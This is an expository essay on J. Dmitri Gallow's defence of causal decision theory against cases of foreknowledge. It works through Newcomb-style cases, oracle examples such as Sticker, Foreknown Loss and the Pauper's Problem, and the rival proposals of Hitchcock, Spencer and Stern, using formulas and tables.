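# J. Dmitri Gallow on Whether Foreknowledge Threatens Causal Decision Theory

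## Causal decision theory and knowledge of the future

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when you are unsure what the world is like. The standard method is to rate how good each possible outcome of an act would be, weight each rating by a probability, and choose the act with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about which probability to use. According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose effects have the greatest expected value. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) asks how CDT fares when you already know something about what your choice will lead to. Several philosophers had thought that such knowledge poses a special problem for CDT, and Gallow argues that it does not.

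Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969, is the usual way to separate the two theories. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) gives a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right about 99% of the time put in the million if he predicted that you would leave the thousand, and nothing if he predicted that you would take it. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it holds the million, so EDT values taking it alone at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. But the million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more. CDT therefore favors taking both. David Lewis, one of the founders of the causal theory, traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional, with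 one-boxers considering what *will* happen if they take one box and two-boxers considering what *would* happen if they took one.

### Foreknowledge and the oracle

Newcomb's predictor needs no access to the future, since he could base his prediction on your character, your habits or the state of your brain. By contrast, on Gallow's definition, you have foreknowledge when you know something at least partly about the future, and the future events it is about caused your belief. Most knowledge of the future does not meet the second condition. You may know that it will snow in Toronto next winter, but you believe it because of past winters, not because of the coming snow.

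In Gallow's examples, any foreknowledge a person has comes from an "oracle", which may be a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream. The mechanism doesn't matter as long as the oracle's prophecies are about future events, are generally caused by those events, and are generally accurate. The person treats these prophecies as they would treat an honest witness's reports of the past.

Oracles may be impossible, but they still matter to a theory of rational choice, because what it is rational to do depends on what you have reason to believe, and a person could have reason to take an oracle seriously even if there are none. Somebody whose fortune teller has been right a thousand times still has to decide what to do about the next prophecy. Ned Hall made the same point about chance in a passage that Price quotes, saying that there need not be crystal balls, so long as there reasonably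 seem to be. In an earlier draft of *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) defined an oracle in terms of information, so that the definition also covered prophecies that fall short of knowledge, and added that he thinks an oracle could exist.

In all the examples, Gallow assumes that the future is as fixed and determinate as the past. If time branched, an oracle might see what happens on one branch, and it would be unclear in what sense she had seen *your* future. Choices can still affect what happens when the future is fixed in this sense. For example, it can be a settled fact that you will catch the train tomorrow, and setting an alarm tonight can be part of the reason you catch it.

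### The two formulas

CDT needs three ingredients. The first is your credence in each possible world, which is your degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that it is the actual one. A "world" here only has to specify what matters to the decision. Since worlds include what you do, you also have a credence that you will choose a given option, called an act credence. The second is the desirability of each world, written D(w).

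The third is an imaging function, which carries the causal information. For an act A, Gallow writes it as would_A. It assigns each world a probability distribution over worlds, where would_A(w)(v) is the probability that world v would result if you performed A in world w. All of this probability must go to worlds where you perform A. Suppose in w you leave a fair coin in your pocket. The imaging function for tossing the coin then gives half its probability to a world where you toss it and it lands heads, and half to one where you toss it and it lands tails.

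Write the credences as a row of numbers, the desirabilities as a column, and the imaging function as a square table with a row for each starting world. The utility of an act is their product:

U(A) = C · would_A · D

Multiplying the last two terms first gives, for each world, the value of what A would bring about there. Call this D_A(w). The formula then becomes a sum over worlds:

U(A) = Σ C(w) · D_A(w)

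Many textbook presentations instead multiply the first two terms first. This gives the probability of each world on the subjunctive supposition that you perform A, that is, how likely the world would be if you were to perform A. The answer is the same. Under CDT, your choice can still be evidence about what somebody predicted, although CDT doesn't use that evidence to compare the acts. Gallow complains in the 2021 draft that the textbook presentation has led people to conclude that your choice can never be such evidence, because they mistake the suppositional probabilities for the chooser's real credences.

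EDT has no imaging function. The news-value of an act is

V(A) = Σ C(w | A) · D(w)

where C(w | A) is your credence in w on the supposition that you do in fact perform A. If you filled in the imaging function with these conditional credences, U(A) would turn into V(A), so the whole dispute between the theories lies in that middle term.

Causalists also differ about how to fill it in. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow sorts them by how much they think is settled about acts you don't perform. Robert Stalnaker, and Allan Gibbard with William Harper, assumed that there is always a definite outcome that would result. Lewis and Brian Skyrms assumed only that each outcome would have a definite chance, an objective probability rather than anyone's credence. Howard Sobel and James Joyce allowed that even the chances might be unsettled. All seven are causal decision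 theorists in Gallow's sense because they all tell you to maximize U under some imaging function.

### No Difference

Gallow uses a case called No Difference to show what CDT commits you to. You may take either the left box, Lefty, or the right box, Righty. Yesterday a predictor put $100 in each box if they predicted you would take Lefty, or $10 in each if they predicted you would take Righty. You are certain that the prediction is accurate, and you care only about the money.

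There are four worlds to consider, and certainty about the predictor rules out two of them.

| World | Your credence | What Lefty would get you | What Righty would get you |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in each box, you take Lefty | C(Lefty) | $100 | $100 |
| $100 in each box, you take Righty | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| $10 in each box, you take Lefty | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 in each box, you take Righty | C(Righty) | $10 | $10 |

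On the supposition that you take Lefty, all your credence goes to the first row, so Lefty's news-value is 100. Righty's is 10 by the same reasoning, and EDT requires you to take Lefty. The causal calculation runs down the last two columns, which are identical, because changing your choice would not change what is in the boxes. Both acts therefore have the same utility:

U(Lefty) = U(Righty) = 100 · C(Lefty) + 10 · C(Righty)

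If you think you are equally likely to take either box, both are worth 55. If you are 90% confident that you will take Lefty, both are worth 91. The values change with your act credences but stay equal, so according to CDT, you never have more reason to take one box than the other.

Many people feel that this must be wrong and that you should obviously take Lefty. Gallow grants the intuition and offers a causalist explanation of it. As you lean toward Lefty, you gain evidence that you will take it, and your credence that the boxes hold $100 ought to rise. As you lean back, it ought to fall. So you control what it is rational for you to believe about the money, and it is easy to mistake this for control over the money itself, which by stipulation you don't have. CDT is also compatible with caring about the news. According to the 2021 draft, you should be much gladder to find yourself taking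 Lefty. This gives you a reason to take it if you care about enjoying that gladness before opening the box, but not if you care only about dollars.

To dispel the illusion, Gallow recommends looking at the choice as a better-informed onlooker would. If a friend is choosing and you can see into the boxes, you see no reason for him to prefer Lefty, whether each box holds $100 or $10. But if he is an evidentialist, Lefty is worth $90 more to him than Righty, so he would pay up to $90 for the right to take it. You could then see $100 in both boxes and watch him pay $90 to take Lefty, which leaves him with $10 when he could have taken the $100 in Righty for free.

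An evidentialist need not be persuaded. She can agree with everything the onlooker thinks, since once you know what the boxes hold, the friend's choice is no further evidence about their contents, and EDT also ranks the two boxes equally. But she denies that someone without the onlooker's information should choose as if he had it. She can also point out that evidentialists end up richer. Suppose the fee for Lefty is $80. Evidentialists pay it, find $100, and leave with $20. Causalists see no benefit in paying, take Righty, and leave with $10. This is a version of an old taunt against two-boxers, "Why ain't you rich?", which Price uses to defend one-boxing. Lewis replied that the predictor had rewarded one-boxers in advance for being irrational, and that the argument was a standoff. I think he was right about the standoff, at least in No Difference, because the case makes the disagreement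 very plain but provides no premise that either side could use and the other would have to accept.

The onlooker test has a more general difficulty. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* describes a soldier who is deciding whether to buy armour. If a time traveller told him that he will die tomorrow, the armour would seem a waste of money, and so it would if she told him that he will survive. Yet with no news, buying it looks sensible. Anyone who accepts those three judgements must accept that you sometimes should not do what you know a better-informed adviser would recommend. The case doesn't count against No Difference, though, because armour affects whether the soldier survives, and Gallow draws his lesson only for facts that you know you cannot affect. His lesson is that intuition about such cases is apt to confuse control over your beliefs with control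 over the world, so you should check it against each onlooker's view.

Gallow concedes that not everyone will draw this lesson from No Difference. He holds only that a true causalist should, and he agrees with Lewis that evidentialists follow "an irrational policy of managing the news". He therefore addresses the rest of his argument to people who already accept the causal verdict in this case, and it could succeed completely without giving an evidentialist reason to change her mind.

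### The supposed threat and Gallow's verdict

No Difference involves a predictor, not an oracle. Oracles seemed worse for CDT than predictors because they give evidence about what happens after the choice, including its effects. In his 1981 article "Causal Decision Theory", Lewis wrote that cases where an agent thinks he may foreknow the outcome of a chance process are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", and he set them aside. Price quotes this passage from page 18 of the article, which confirms Gallow's citation, though the remark is also attributed to a letter Lewis wrote to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in 1982. Price quotes a different and gloomier remark from that letter, that it seemed to Lewis "completely unclear what conduct would be rational" in such a case.

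Price concluded that causalists should accept a partly subjective account of causation. Jack Spencer denied that certain kinds of foreknowledge are possible, to protect CDT from cases he regarded as counterexamples. Christopher Hitchcock proposed a decision theory that departs from orthodox CDT only when the chooser has foreknowledge. Reuben Stern proposed another, in which you hold your foreknowledge fixed when you ask what each act would bring about.

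Gallow argues that foreknowledge poses no new problem for CDT. He divides the troublesome cases into three groups. In the first, CDT's advice sounds odd, but no odder than its advice in No Difference, so a causalist who accepts that advice has no reason to reject this. In the second, the advice really is bad, but the fault lies in the theory of subjunctive supposition used to fill in the imaging function. The third group does raise a problem for CDT, but one it already had. Its advice can change with your credence about what you will choose, as it does for a traveller trying to avoid Death when Death has predicted which city the traveller will pick.

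This defends CDT under a suitable imaging function, but not every published version of it. Gallow says that Lewis's version may face new problems, and went further in the 2021 draft, holding that most existing versions should be rejected. A critic might suspect that anyone free to redesign the imaging function can explain away any counterexample. The defense is only as good as the independent reasons for the redesign, which Gallow looks for in ordinary coin bets that involve no oracle.

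## When the fact that matters is beyond your control

Some prophecies concern facts that you can't affect, although your choice gives you evidence about them. Gallow's main example is Sticker. On Christmas Eve, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One holds this year's hottest toy and the other a lump of coal, but you don't know which is which. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of the gifts. Where you put it doesn't affect who gets which gift. An oracle then tells you that the toy is in the gift you will put the sticker on.

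Intuitively, you should put the sticker on your own gift. But under CDT you have no more reason to put it there than on your sister's gift, because a sticker doesn't change what Santa packed.

This verdict depends on what would have happened if you had chosen differently. Suppose you put the sticker on your gift, and it holds the toy. Gallow thinks that if you had put the sticker on your sister's gift instead, her gift would still have held the coal. He imagines that you choose independently of anything earlier, and works forward from there. You might instead reason that the oracle had already spoken and that she tells the truth, so Santa must have given your sister the toy. Gallow thinks this holds too much fixed. The oracle said what she said because of what you were going to do, so your choice is one of the things that led to her words, and you can't keep all of those things fixed while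 changing your choice. Gallow assumes, without arguing for it, that working forward from an independent choice is the right way to reason when deciding what to do.

### Hitchcock's rule

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, developed a theory that does favor your own gift. In Gallow's notation, it differs from CDT in the order of two steps. Let C0 be the credences you would have with no evidence at all, and let E be everything you have learned. CDT takes in the evidence first and then supposes the act:

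U(A) = (C0 | E) · would_A · D

Hitchcock supposes the act first and takes in the evidence afterwards:

H(A) = (C0 · would_A) | E · D

In Sticker there are four worlds, since you have either the toy or the coal and the sticker goes on either your gift or your sister's. We can give each world a starting credence of 1/4 and value the toy at 1 and the coal at 0. The oracle's news leaves two worlds, one where you have the toy and sticker your own gift, and one where you have the coal and sticker your sister's.

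On Hitchcock's rule, you suppose an act first and then update on the oracle's news. If you suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift, you are equally likely to have the toy or the coal until the news rules out the coal, so H is 1. If you suppose that you put it on your sister's gift, the news rules out your having the toy, so H is 0. Under CDT, you update on the news first, which leaves two worlds with a credence of 1/2 each. Supposing either act doesn't change what is in your gift, so both acts have a utility of 1/2.

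There is a good case for Hitchcock's order, because Hitchcock never compares acts using worlds that your evidence excludes. When a causalist supposes that you sticker your own gift, they give half of the probability to a world where the sticker is on the coal. But you are certain that this won't happen, because the oracle has told you so.

Hitchcock also bases the rule on a theory of choice. Like Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour before him, he treats a choice as an intervention, an event that no other factor in the situation causes. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, explains why this affects the order in which you consider the evidence and the intervention. If you start with the evidence, you learn what it would show if nobody had intervened, but a person who chooses does intervene. The rule also keeps the causalist's verdict in No Difference. An intervention has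 no link to whatever the predictor based his prediction on, so it is no evidence about the money. The oracle, however, sees what you do whatever the cause, so an intervention is still evidence about Santa.

Choices are probably not always interventions of this kind. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a Newcomb predictor who errs only because he doesn't know all the factors that determine your choice. Nothing intervenes on such a choice, yet you still face a decision. Schwarz adds that an outside disturbance to the causal chain might be a random electrical fluctuation in your muscles, which you don't control either. He concludes that repairing the proposal leads back to roughly the decision theory of Lewis and Skyrms.

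### Whether the sticker affects Santa

You could also defend the intuition about Sticker by claiming that the sticker does affect what Santa packed. Gallow took the structure of the case from an unpublished paper by John Roberts, who argues for this conclusion. Roberts reasons that if you want the toy, it is rational to sticker your own gift as a way of getting the toy, and that stickering the gift must therefore cause Santa to have given you the toy. Gallow reads Price as agreeing with Roberts.

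Price arrives at his view by considering bets on a fair coin. Suppose you must choose between two free bets, one that pays $100 on heads and one that pays $50 on tails. Heads is the better bet given the chances, worth $50 against $25. But a reliable informant who has seen the future tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Given this news, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails is worth $49.50. Lewis thought it would be an "obvious blunder" to keep your credence at one half after such news. If you are also allowed not to bet, however, the news concerns only what happens *if* you bet. Lewis designed his version of CDT to leave out evidence that depends on your act in this way, so it goes back to favoring heads. Price finds it implausible that the option to decline should change which bet is better.

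To resolve the tension, Price ties causation to evidence. Roughly, B depends causally on A if an expert agent deciding whether to bring about A would treat A as evidence about B. He models this on Hall's proposal that chance is, by definition, an expert on what to believe given your evidence. On Price's view, the sticker affects the gift, and CDT and EDT both favor putting it on your own.

Price denies that, on his view, giving up cigarettes could cause a smoker to lack a gene that inclines people both to smoke and to develop cancer. He argues that a self-aware smoker already knows about her urge to smoke, and once she takes it into account, she learns nothing more about the gene from her decision. So he can avoid the familiar medical counterexamples, but he still has to accept that causal facts depend on an agent's perspective. Stern notes that few causal decision theorists, if any, accept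 this.

Gallow assumes, without arguing against Roberts and Price, that the sticker has no effect on Santa, and asks what a causalist who agrees should do. He answers that Sticker is the same as No Difference, except that an oracle replaces the predictor, and he applies the same onlooker test. If your sister had to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, anyone who could see inside the gifts would think she was wasting her money, whichever gift held the toy.

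An evidentialist has no more reason to be persuaded by this test than she had in No Difference. Price could add that an onlooker isn't deciding anything, and so doesn't have the point of view that causal claims belong to.

The comparison is a bigger problem for Hitchcock, who accepts the causal verdict in No Difference. If he accepts it because good news about things you can't affect is no reason to act, he should be indifferent about the sticker too. He can treat predictors and oracles differently if his reason is instead that a free choice gives no evidence about the past, but then he is reasoning as an evidentialist with an unusual view of what a choice is. Gallow uses this point against Meek and Glymour, who held that CDT and EDT disagree only about whether choices are interventions. Even if your choice is an intervention, the two theories disagree about the sticker, so they must also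 disagree about what is rational.

Stern tests Hitchcock's rule with Fallen Door, a case by Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will rob one of 1,000 houses at random, and a crystal ball shows you that your front door will be broken tomorrow. You could kick the door down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little. Given that you kicked it down, the broken door would be no sign of a burglary, and the probability of one would be only 1 in 1,000. Under Hitchcock's rule, you should therefore kick the door down if you care enough about your belongings, even though doing so has no effect on which house the burglar picks.

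Stern allows that kicking the door might be the right response, but it is harder to say this about smoking in another of his cases. In *The Chances of Choices*, he asks you to imagine that you are pregnant and an oracle says your baby will be underweight. Underweight babies have a better prognosis if their mothers smoked, because smoking is a less dangerous cause of low weight than the genetic condition that might otherwise explain it. Hitchcock's rule therefore gives you a reason to start smoking, even though smoking would not remove the condition. Intuition favors CDT here, whereas it favored Hitchcock's rule in Sticker, so a causalist who trusts the intuition about Sticker has to explain why this one should count for less.

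### Foreknown Loss

Gallow defends CDT's verdict in Sticker, but not everything that causalists have said about oracles. In Foreknown Loss, somebody is about to flip a fair coin and offers you a bet on it. The bet costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, so you would gain $100 on heads and lose $50 on tails. Before you decide, the oracle tells you that the coin will land tails.

Suppose you fill in the imaging function with chances, as Lewis in effect does. The probability that the coin would land heads if you bet is then its chance of landing heads given that you bet, which is 50%. The value of betting is

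½ · 100 + ½ · (−50) = 25

and the value of refusing is 0. Betting has this value in every world, so it doesn't matter which worlds the oracle has ruled out. CDT now favors a bet that you know you will lose. Gallow calls this terrible advice, and he and Jack Spencer agree that the imaging function is at fault. They disagree about what is wrong with it.

Spencer (2020) rejects the claim that the chance of heads is 50%. In *No Crystal Balls*, he argues that there can be no crystal balls, meaning things in the present that carry news of parts of the future that are still undetermined. If the oracle really knows that the coin will land tails, he thinks the chance of heads is 0, and the calculation with chances gives −50. Apart from decision theory, he also wants to defend the Present Principle, a simple rule that your credences should match your expectations of the present chances. A real crystal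 ball would be a counterexample to this rule.

Gallow thinks the chance of heads is still 50%, although you should be more confident of tails. But he denies that what would happen if you bet always follows the chances. Howard Sobel and Wlodek Rabinowicz had noticed that supposing by the chances breaks a rule called Strong Centering, which says that if you perform A in world w, then w is the world that would result from performing A. So if you do in fact bet and lose, then you would lose if you bet. Lewis included a counterpart of this rule in his 1973 theory of counterfactuals but left the rule out of his decision theory, and Gallow can't find a clear reason why.

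Adding Strong Centering changes the value of betting only in worlds where you do bet. It is now 100 if you bet and the coin lands heads, and −50 if you bet and it lands tails. In worlds where you refuse, it is still 25. Since you know that the coin will land tails, your credence is C(bet) that you will bet and lose, and 1 − C(bet) that you will refuse. The utility of betting is therefore

U(bet) = −50 · C(bet) + 25 · (1 − C(bet)) = 25 − 75 · C(bet)

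This is zero when C(bet) is 1/3. CDT favors refusing if you are more confident than this that you will bet, and betting if you are less confident. Gallow thinks advice that shifts with your predictions in this way is usually based on a sound idea, but not here. If you are nearly sure that you will refuse, the formula gives the bet a value of almost $25, even though you know that the coin will land tails and that betting wouldn't change this.

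Gallow finds the missing rule in an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline a bet on heads, somebody flips the coin, and it lands heads. A friend says, "If you had taken the bet, you would have won." At the time you declined, the chance of winning if you bet was only 50%, but the friend's remark seems certainly true. When we imagine you taking the bet, we keep the result of the toss as it was, because your bet had no influence on it. Gallow turns this into a rule called Causal Independence. If your choice doesn't causally affect whether φ is true, then for any act A,

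would_A(w)(φ) = 1 if φ is true at w, and 0 if φ is false at w.

In Foreknown Loss, whether you bet doesn't affect how the coin lands. So in every world where the coin lands tails, betting would lose you $50, whether or not you bet in that world. The table compares the value of betting under the three ways of supposing that you bet.

| World | Chances only | Strong Centering added | Causal Independence |
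|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, you bet | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Heads, you refuse | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Tails, you bet | 25 | −50 | −50 |
| Tails, you refuse | 25 | 25 | −50 |
| Utility once you know it will be tails | 25 | 25 − 75 · C(bet) | −50 |

If there is no oracle and your credence in heads is one half whatever you do, all three columns give betting a utility of 25. Gallow's change therefore doesn't affect CDT's advice about ordinary coin bets, so our judgements about which of those bets to accept can't support the change. Support has to come from judgements about what would have happened, such as the one about Morgenbesser's coin.

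Spencer could reply that the friend is going by the chances as they are now, since the chance of heads is no longer 50% once the coin has landed. Morgenbesser's coin may therefore not decide between Spencer's diagnosis and Gallow's. Either would stop CDT from recommending the bet, but Gallow's also works for somebody who is convinced, rightly or wrongly, that the coin is fair and the oracle reliable. Spencer would have to tell this person that her beliefs about chance are mistaken, because if she kept them and supposed by the chances, CDT would still recommend the bet.

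Hitchcock's theory needs neither repair. Even if you use the chances to suppose that you bet, heads and tails are equally likely. Once you then take the oracle's news into account, only tails is left, so H is −50. Foreknown Loss alone therefore gives no reason to prefer Gallow's theory to Hitchcock's. The reason has to come from Sticker, Fallen Door and the underweight baby.

### What the repair costs

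In an appendix, Gallow gives a recipe for an imaging function that satisfies both rules. If you perform A in world w, the result is w. If you don't, the function changes your act to A, leaves everything that isn't an effect of your act as it was, and gives the effects whatever probabilities their causes determine. Following this recipe requires first knowing what causes what. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain causation in terms of what would have happened, as Lewis did, because the explanation would be circular. It is less of a problem for a decision theorist, since CDT already relies on causal information.

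Gallow also has to give up Lewis's version of CDT. Lewis spent much of his 1981 article arguing that the differences between his version and its rivals were unimportant, but in Foreknown Loss, supposing by the chances rather than holding the coin fixed makes a $75 difference. Gallow says that none of the major causal theorists explicitly discussed the constraint he adds. He is therefore defending a new version of the theory, though one on which you should still maximize U.

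Causal Independence also needs some restriction if the world is deterministic. Your choice affects neither the laws of nature nor the initial state of the universe, so the rule would hold both fixed when you suppose a different choice. But together they entail your actual choice. This causes no problem in Foreknown Loss, where the worlds specify only the coin and the bet. In a related account of counterfactuals from 2023, Gallow allows that the laws would have been the same if you had chosen differently, and that the initial state would have been the same, without concluding that both would have been the same together. Schwarz objects in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* that this account gives strange advice about bets. It tells you to accept a deal that pays $1 if no law is violated and costs you $1 otherwise, and to accept a similar deal on the initial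 conditions. Yet it leaves unclear whether you should accept a single deal that is meant to combine the two. Gallow replied in the comments that he liked the argument but was still undecided.

Another of Schwarz's objections concerns Morgenbesser's coin. Suppose that if you bet, somebody flips the coin gently with the left hand, and if you don't, they flip it vigorously with the right. You decline, and it lands heads. Schwarz thinks it is false that you would have won if you had bet, since there would have been an entirely different toss. Gallow answered that in this version your bet does influence how the coin lands, through the speed and spin that each hand gives it. Schwarz then stipulated that every speed and spin is as likely with one hand as with the other, and he still judged it false that you would have won.

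If changing hands is enough to make the result depend on your choice, the verdict in Foreknown Loss depends on how the coin is tossed. Suppose you refuse the bet, and the oracle foresaw a right-handed toss landing tails. She told you nothing about how a left-handed toss would have landed. Causal Independence no longer applies to the result, and with Strong Centering alone the utility of betting is again 25 − 75 · C(bet). Ordinary tosses may not be much more independent of your choice, since saying "I'll take it" could delay the flip by a fraction of a second.

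## When the foretold outcome depends on your choice

Gallow's Causal Independence rule applies only to prophecies about things you don't influence. But an oracle might also foresee whether you will survive a battle, which depends partly on the armour you wear. CDT's advice in such cases can change with your credence about what you will do. Gallow argues that CDT's advice already changes in this way in two cases that involve no oracle.

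### Death and cake in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, a case Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, you must travel to Aleppo or Damascus. Death is waiting in one of them, and you die if you go there. Your choice has no effect on where he waits, because he settled that earlier by predicting which city you would choose. His predictions are extremely reliable.

Suppose that they are perfect, and that surviving is worth 1 and dying 0. Going to Aleppo would save you if Death is in Damascus, and he is in Damascus only if that is where you will go. The same holds with the cities reversed, so

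U(Aleppo) = C(Damascus)

U(Damascus) = C(Aleppo)

where C(Damascus) is your credence that you will go to Damascus. If you are 70% confident that you will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 0.3 and Damascus 0.7, and CDT requires you to go to Damascus. But as you set out for Damascus, you become confident that Death is there, and CDT now requires you to go to Aleppo.

Cake in Damascus is the reverse case. Your fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she predicted you would choose, and you want the cake. U(Aleppo) = C(Aleppo) and U(Damascus) = C(Damascus), so CDT favors whichever city you already expect to visit.

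EDT ranks the two cities equally in both cases, since you are certain to meet Death, or to find cake, wherever you go. You might also feel that it doesn't matter which city you pick. Gallow thinks this feeling is the reverse of the illusion in No Difference, where you controlled what you should believe about the money but not the money itself. Here, you can't avoid believing that Death awaits you, but you can avoid Death. If he is in Aleppo, going to Damascus would save your life, and an onlooker who knew where he was would think your choice mattered.

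### The same pattern with an oracle

In Choosing the Chances, you must flip either a black coin or a white one. The black coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and the white coin has a 2/3 chance of landing tails. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose anything. An oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails.

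If you do flip the black coin, then you lose $90, and by Strong Centering that is what flipping it would bring about. If you flip the white coin instead, the oracle's news was about the white coin. The black coin would still have had its usual chances, so flipping it would have been worth

⅔ · 90 + ⅓ · (−90) = 30

Weighting these two values by your credence in each act gives

U(black) = −90 · C(black) + 30 · (1 − C(black)) = 30 − 120 · C(black)

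Flipping the white coin is always worth 0, and flipping the black coin is also worth 0 when C(black) is 1/4. CDT recommends white if you are more confident than this that you will flip black, and black if you are less confident. As in Death in Damascus, CDT recommends against whichever act you become confident of choosing.

In the Pauper's Problem, a prince is sending you into battle tomorrow. You could spend your life savings on armour, which would raise your chance of surviving from 10% to 90%. An oracle tells you that you will survive. Let your life be worth 10 and your savings 1. If you buy the armour and survive, you end up with 10, whereas going without it would have been worth 0.1 · 11 + 0.9 · 1 = 2. If you refrain and survive, you end up with 11, whereas buying the armour would have been worth 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9. Therefore

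U(buy) = 10 · C(buy) + 9 · (1 − C(buy)) = 9 + C(buy)

U(refrain) = 2 · C(buy) + 11 · (1 − C(buy)) = 11 − 9 · C(buy)

These are equal when C(buy) is 1/5. CDT favors buying the armour when C(buy) is higher and refraining when it is lower, the same pattern as in Cake in Damascus.

| What you do | What you get | What the other act would have been worth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip black | −90 | 0 | −90 |
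| Flip white | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Buy the armour | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Refrain | 11 | 9 | +2 |

EDT evaluates each option only by what you get if you choose it. It therefore recommends flipping the white coin, since 0 is better than −90, and going without the armour, since 11 is better than 10. Hitchcock's rule gives the same figures.

### The fatalist's case

Many people would find both cases easy. They would reason that the coin is going to land tails, so you shouldn't bet on heads, and that you are going to survive, so you should keep your savings. Gallow calls this reasoning fatalistic, but there are good arguments for it.

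A fatalist can point out that you know how each option will turn out before you choose. If you flip the black coin, you will lose $90, and if you flip the white one, you won't. CDT can value the black coin at $30 only by counting a two-thirds chance of heads, but you know it won't land heads. Similarly, CDT counts a 90% risk of death against going without armour, although you know you won't die. In Foreknown Loss, the oracle also foretold tails, and even Gallow said you shouldn't bet.

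The fatalist can also point to results. Suppose a reliable oracle tells a thousand paupers that they will survive. Nearly all of them do, with or without armour, but only those who did not buy it still have their savings. Price would be sympathetic, since he holds that when your evidence conflicts with the facts about chance or causation, it is rational to choose according to the evidence.

Gallow replies that knowing the coin will land tails is different from knowing it will land tails no matter what you do. In Foreknown Loss you know both, because betting doesn't affect the toss. In Choosing the Chances you know only that the coin you will actually flip will land tails. If that is the white coin, the oracle hasn't told you how the black one would have landed.

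Gallow again asks what an onlooker would think, this time one who knows which act a friend will choose. If the friend flips the black coin, they throw away $90, and if they flip the white coin, they turn down a good bet, so they choose the worse option either way. A pauper chooses the better option either way, because one who doesn't buy the armour keeps their savings and loses nothing by it, and one who does buy it has very probably saved their life.

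This shows that a fatalist can't argue that the outcome is settled whatever you do. But the argument from results doesn't need that premise, so this reply, like the one about No Difference, mainly helps causalists. It gives them a reason to distrust natural judgements like that of Schwarz's soldier, who thought armour would be a waste once he heard that he would survive, even though he might survive because of the armour.

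### Other ways to value the armour

Adam Bales argued in 2016 that the Pauper's Problem doesn't threaten CDT, because different imaging functions yield different verdicts. One of his versions of CDT always favors buying the armour, and another always favors not buying it. Gallow answers that each of these versions violates either Strong Centering or Causal Independence, and so gives bad advice in Choosing the Chances or Foreknown Loss.

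If you suppose by the chances alone, armour is worth 9 and going without it is worth 2 in every world, so you should always buy it. But flipping the black coin is also worth $30 in every world, so you should flip it even if you are certain that you will do so and lose $90. Fatalists would also reject the advice to flip, so Gallow can use the case against this way of supposing without assuming that fatalists are wrong.

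Wlodek Rabinowicz avoids this result in *Letters from Long Ago* (2009) by using "centered" chances. If you perform an act and some event then happens, the centered chance of the event given the act is 1, however unlikely the event was beforehand. This builds Strong Centering into the chances and leads to the figures in the table.

However, Gallow's two rules don't exclude every decisive version. One imaging function holds fixed whatever the oracle foretold, so that a pauper who buys armour and survives would also have survived without it. This function satisfies both Strong Centering and Causal Independence, which doesn't forbid holding fixed things that your act affects. It gives the right answer in Foreknown Loss, and under it you should always flip the white coin and keep your savings. Stern's theory works in much this way. To reject it, Gallow has to rely on another part of his recipe,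 which gives the effects of an act the probabilities their causes determine. Armour affects whether you survive, so you shouldn't hold your survival fixed when you suppose that you go without armour.

### The defect Gallow accepts

Gallow thinks CDT is right about how much good each act would do in these cases, but not about which acts are permissible. If you are only 10% confident that you will flip the black coin, CDT requires you to flip it, then forbids you to do so as you reach for it. If you are only 10% confident that you will buy the armour, CDT forbids you to buy it, then requires you to once you have decided to anyway. He thinks you can't lose a permission just by using it, or escape a prohibition just by violating it.

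You could have known before leaving for Aleppo that going there would be evidence that Death was there. Yet CDT treats this as a reason to reconsider only after you have decided to go. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), Gallow says this delay bothers him most. He thinks a theory of rational choice should take such information into account from the start.

Other causalists are less worried. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, calls the dependence of CDT's advice on your act credences "a fact of life for CDT". She builds on Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which you become more confident that you will choose whichever act currently looks better, compare the acts again, and repeat until your credences settle. In Choosing the Chances, your credence in flipping black settles at 1/4, where CDT is indifferent between the coins. A pauper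 who starts above 1/5 ends up buying the armour, and one who starts below it ends up refraining.

This makes the advice stable by the end of deliberation. But two paupers with the same desires and the same prospects in battle could get opposite advice only because they started with different expectations about themselves. Fusco's own version is more permissive, since it lets you move toward an act that looks worse now if it would look better once you were confident of choosing it. A pauper who expects to buy the armour could therefore reason her way to not buying it.

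### A stable rule and Spencer's objection

Gallow's own alternative is to ask, for each act, how much better or worse than the other act it would seem if you learned that you had chosen it. Write U_A for the utilities you would assign after learning that you had chosen A. The score of A against B is

R(A, B) = U_A(A) − U_A(B)

In a choice between two acts, you should choose A if R(A, B) is greater than R(B, A). These scores don't depend on how likely you think you are to choose either act. In Newcomb's problem, the rule agrees with CDT, because taking both boxes always seems $1,000 better than taking one.

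Gallow applies the rule to a version of Death in Damascus in which Death predicts imperfectly and tends to guess Damascus. If you go to Damascus, Death is there with 90% probability, but if you go to Aleppo, he is there with only 60% probability. With survival worth 10, Aleppo scores 4 − 6 = −2 and Damascus scores 1 − 9 = −8. By this rule, you should go to Aleppo, whatever you expect to do. Under orthodox CDT, you should go to Damascus if you are more than 80% confident that you will go to Aleppo.

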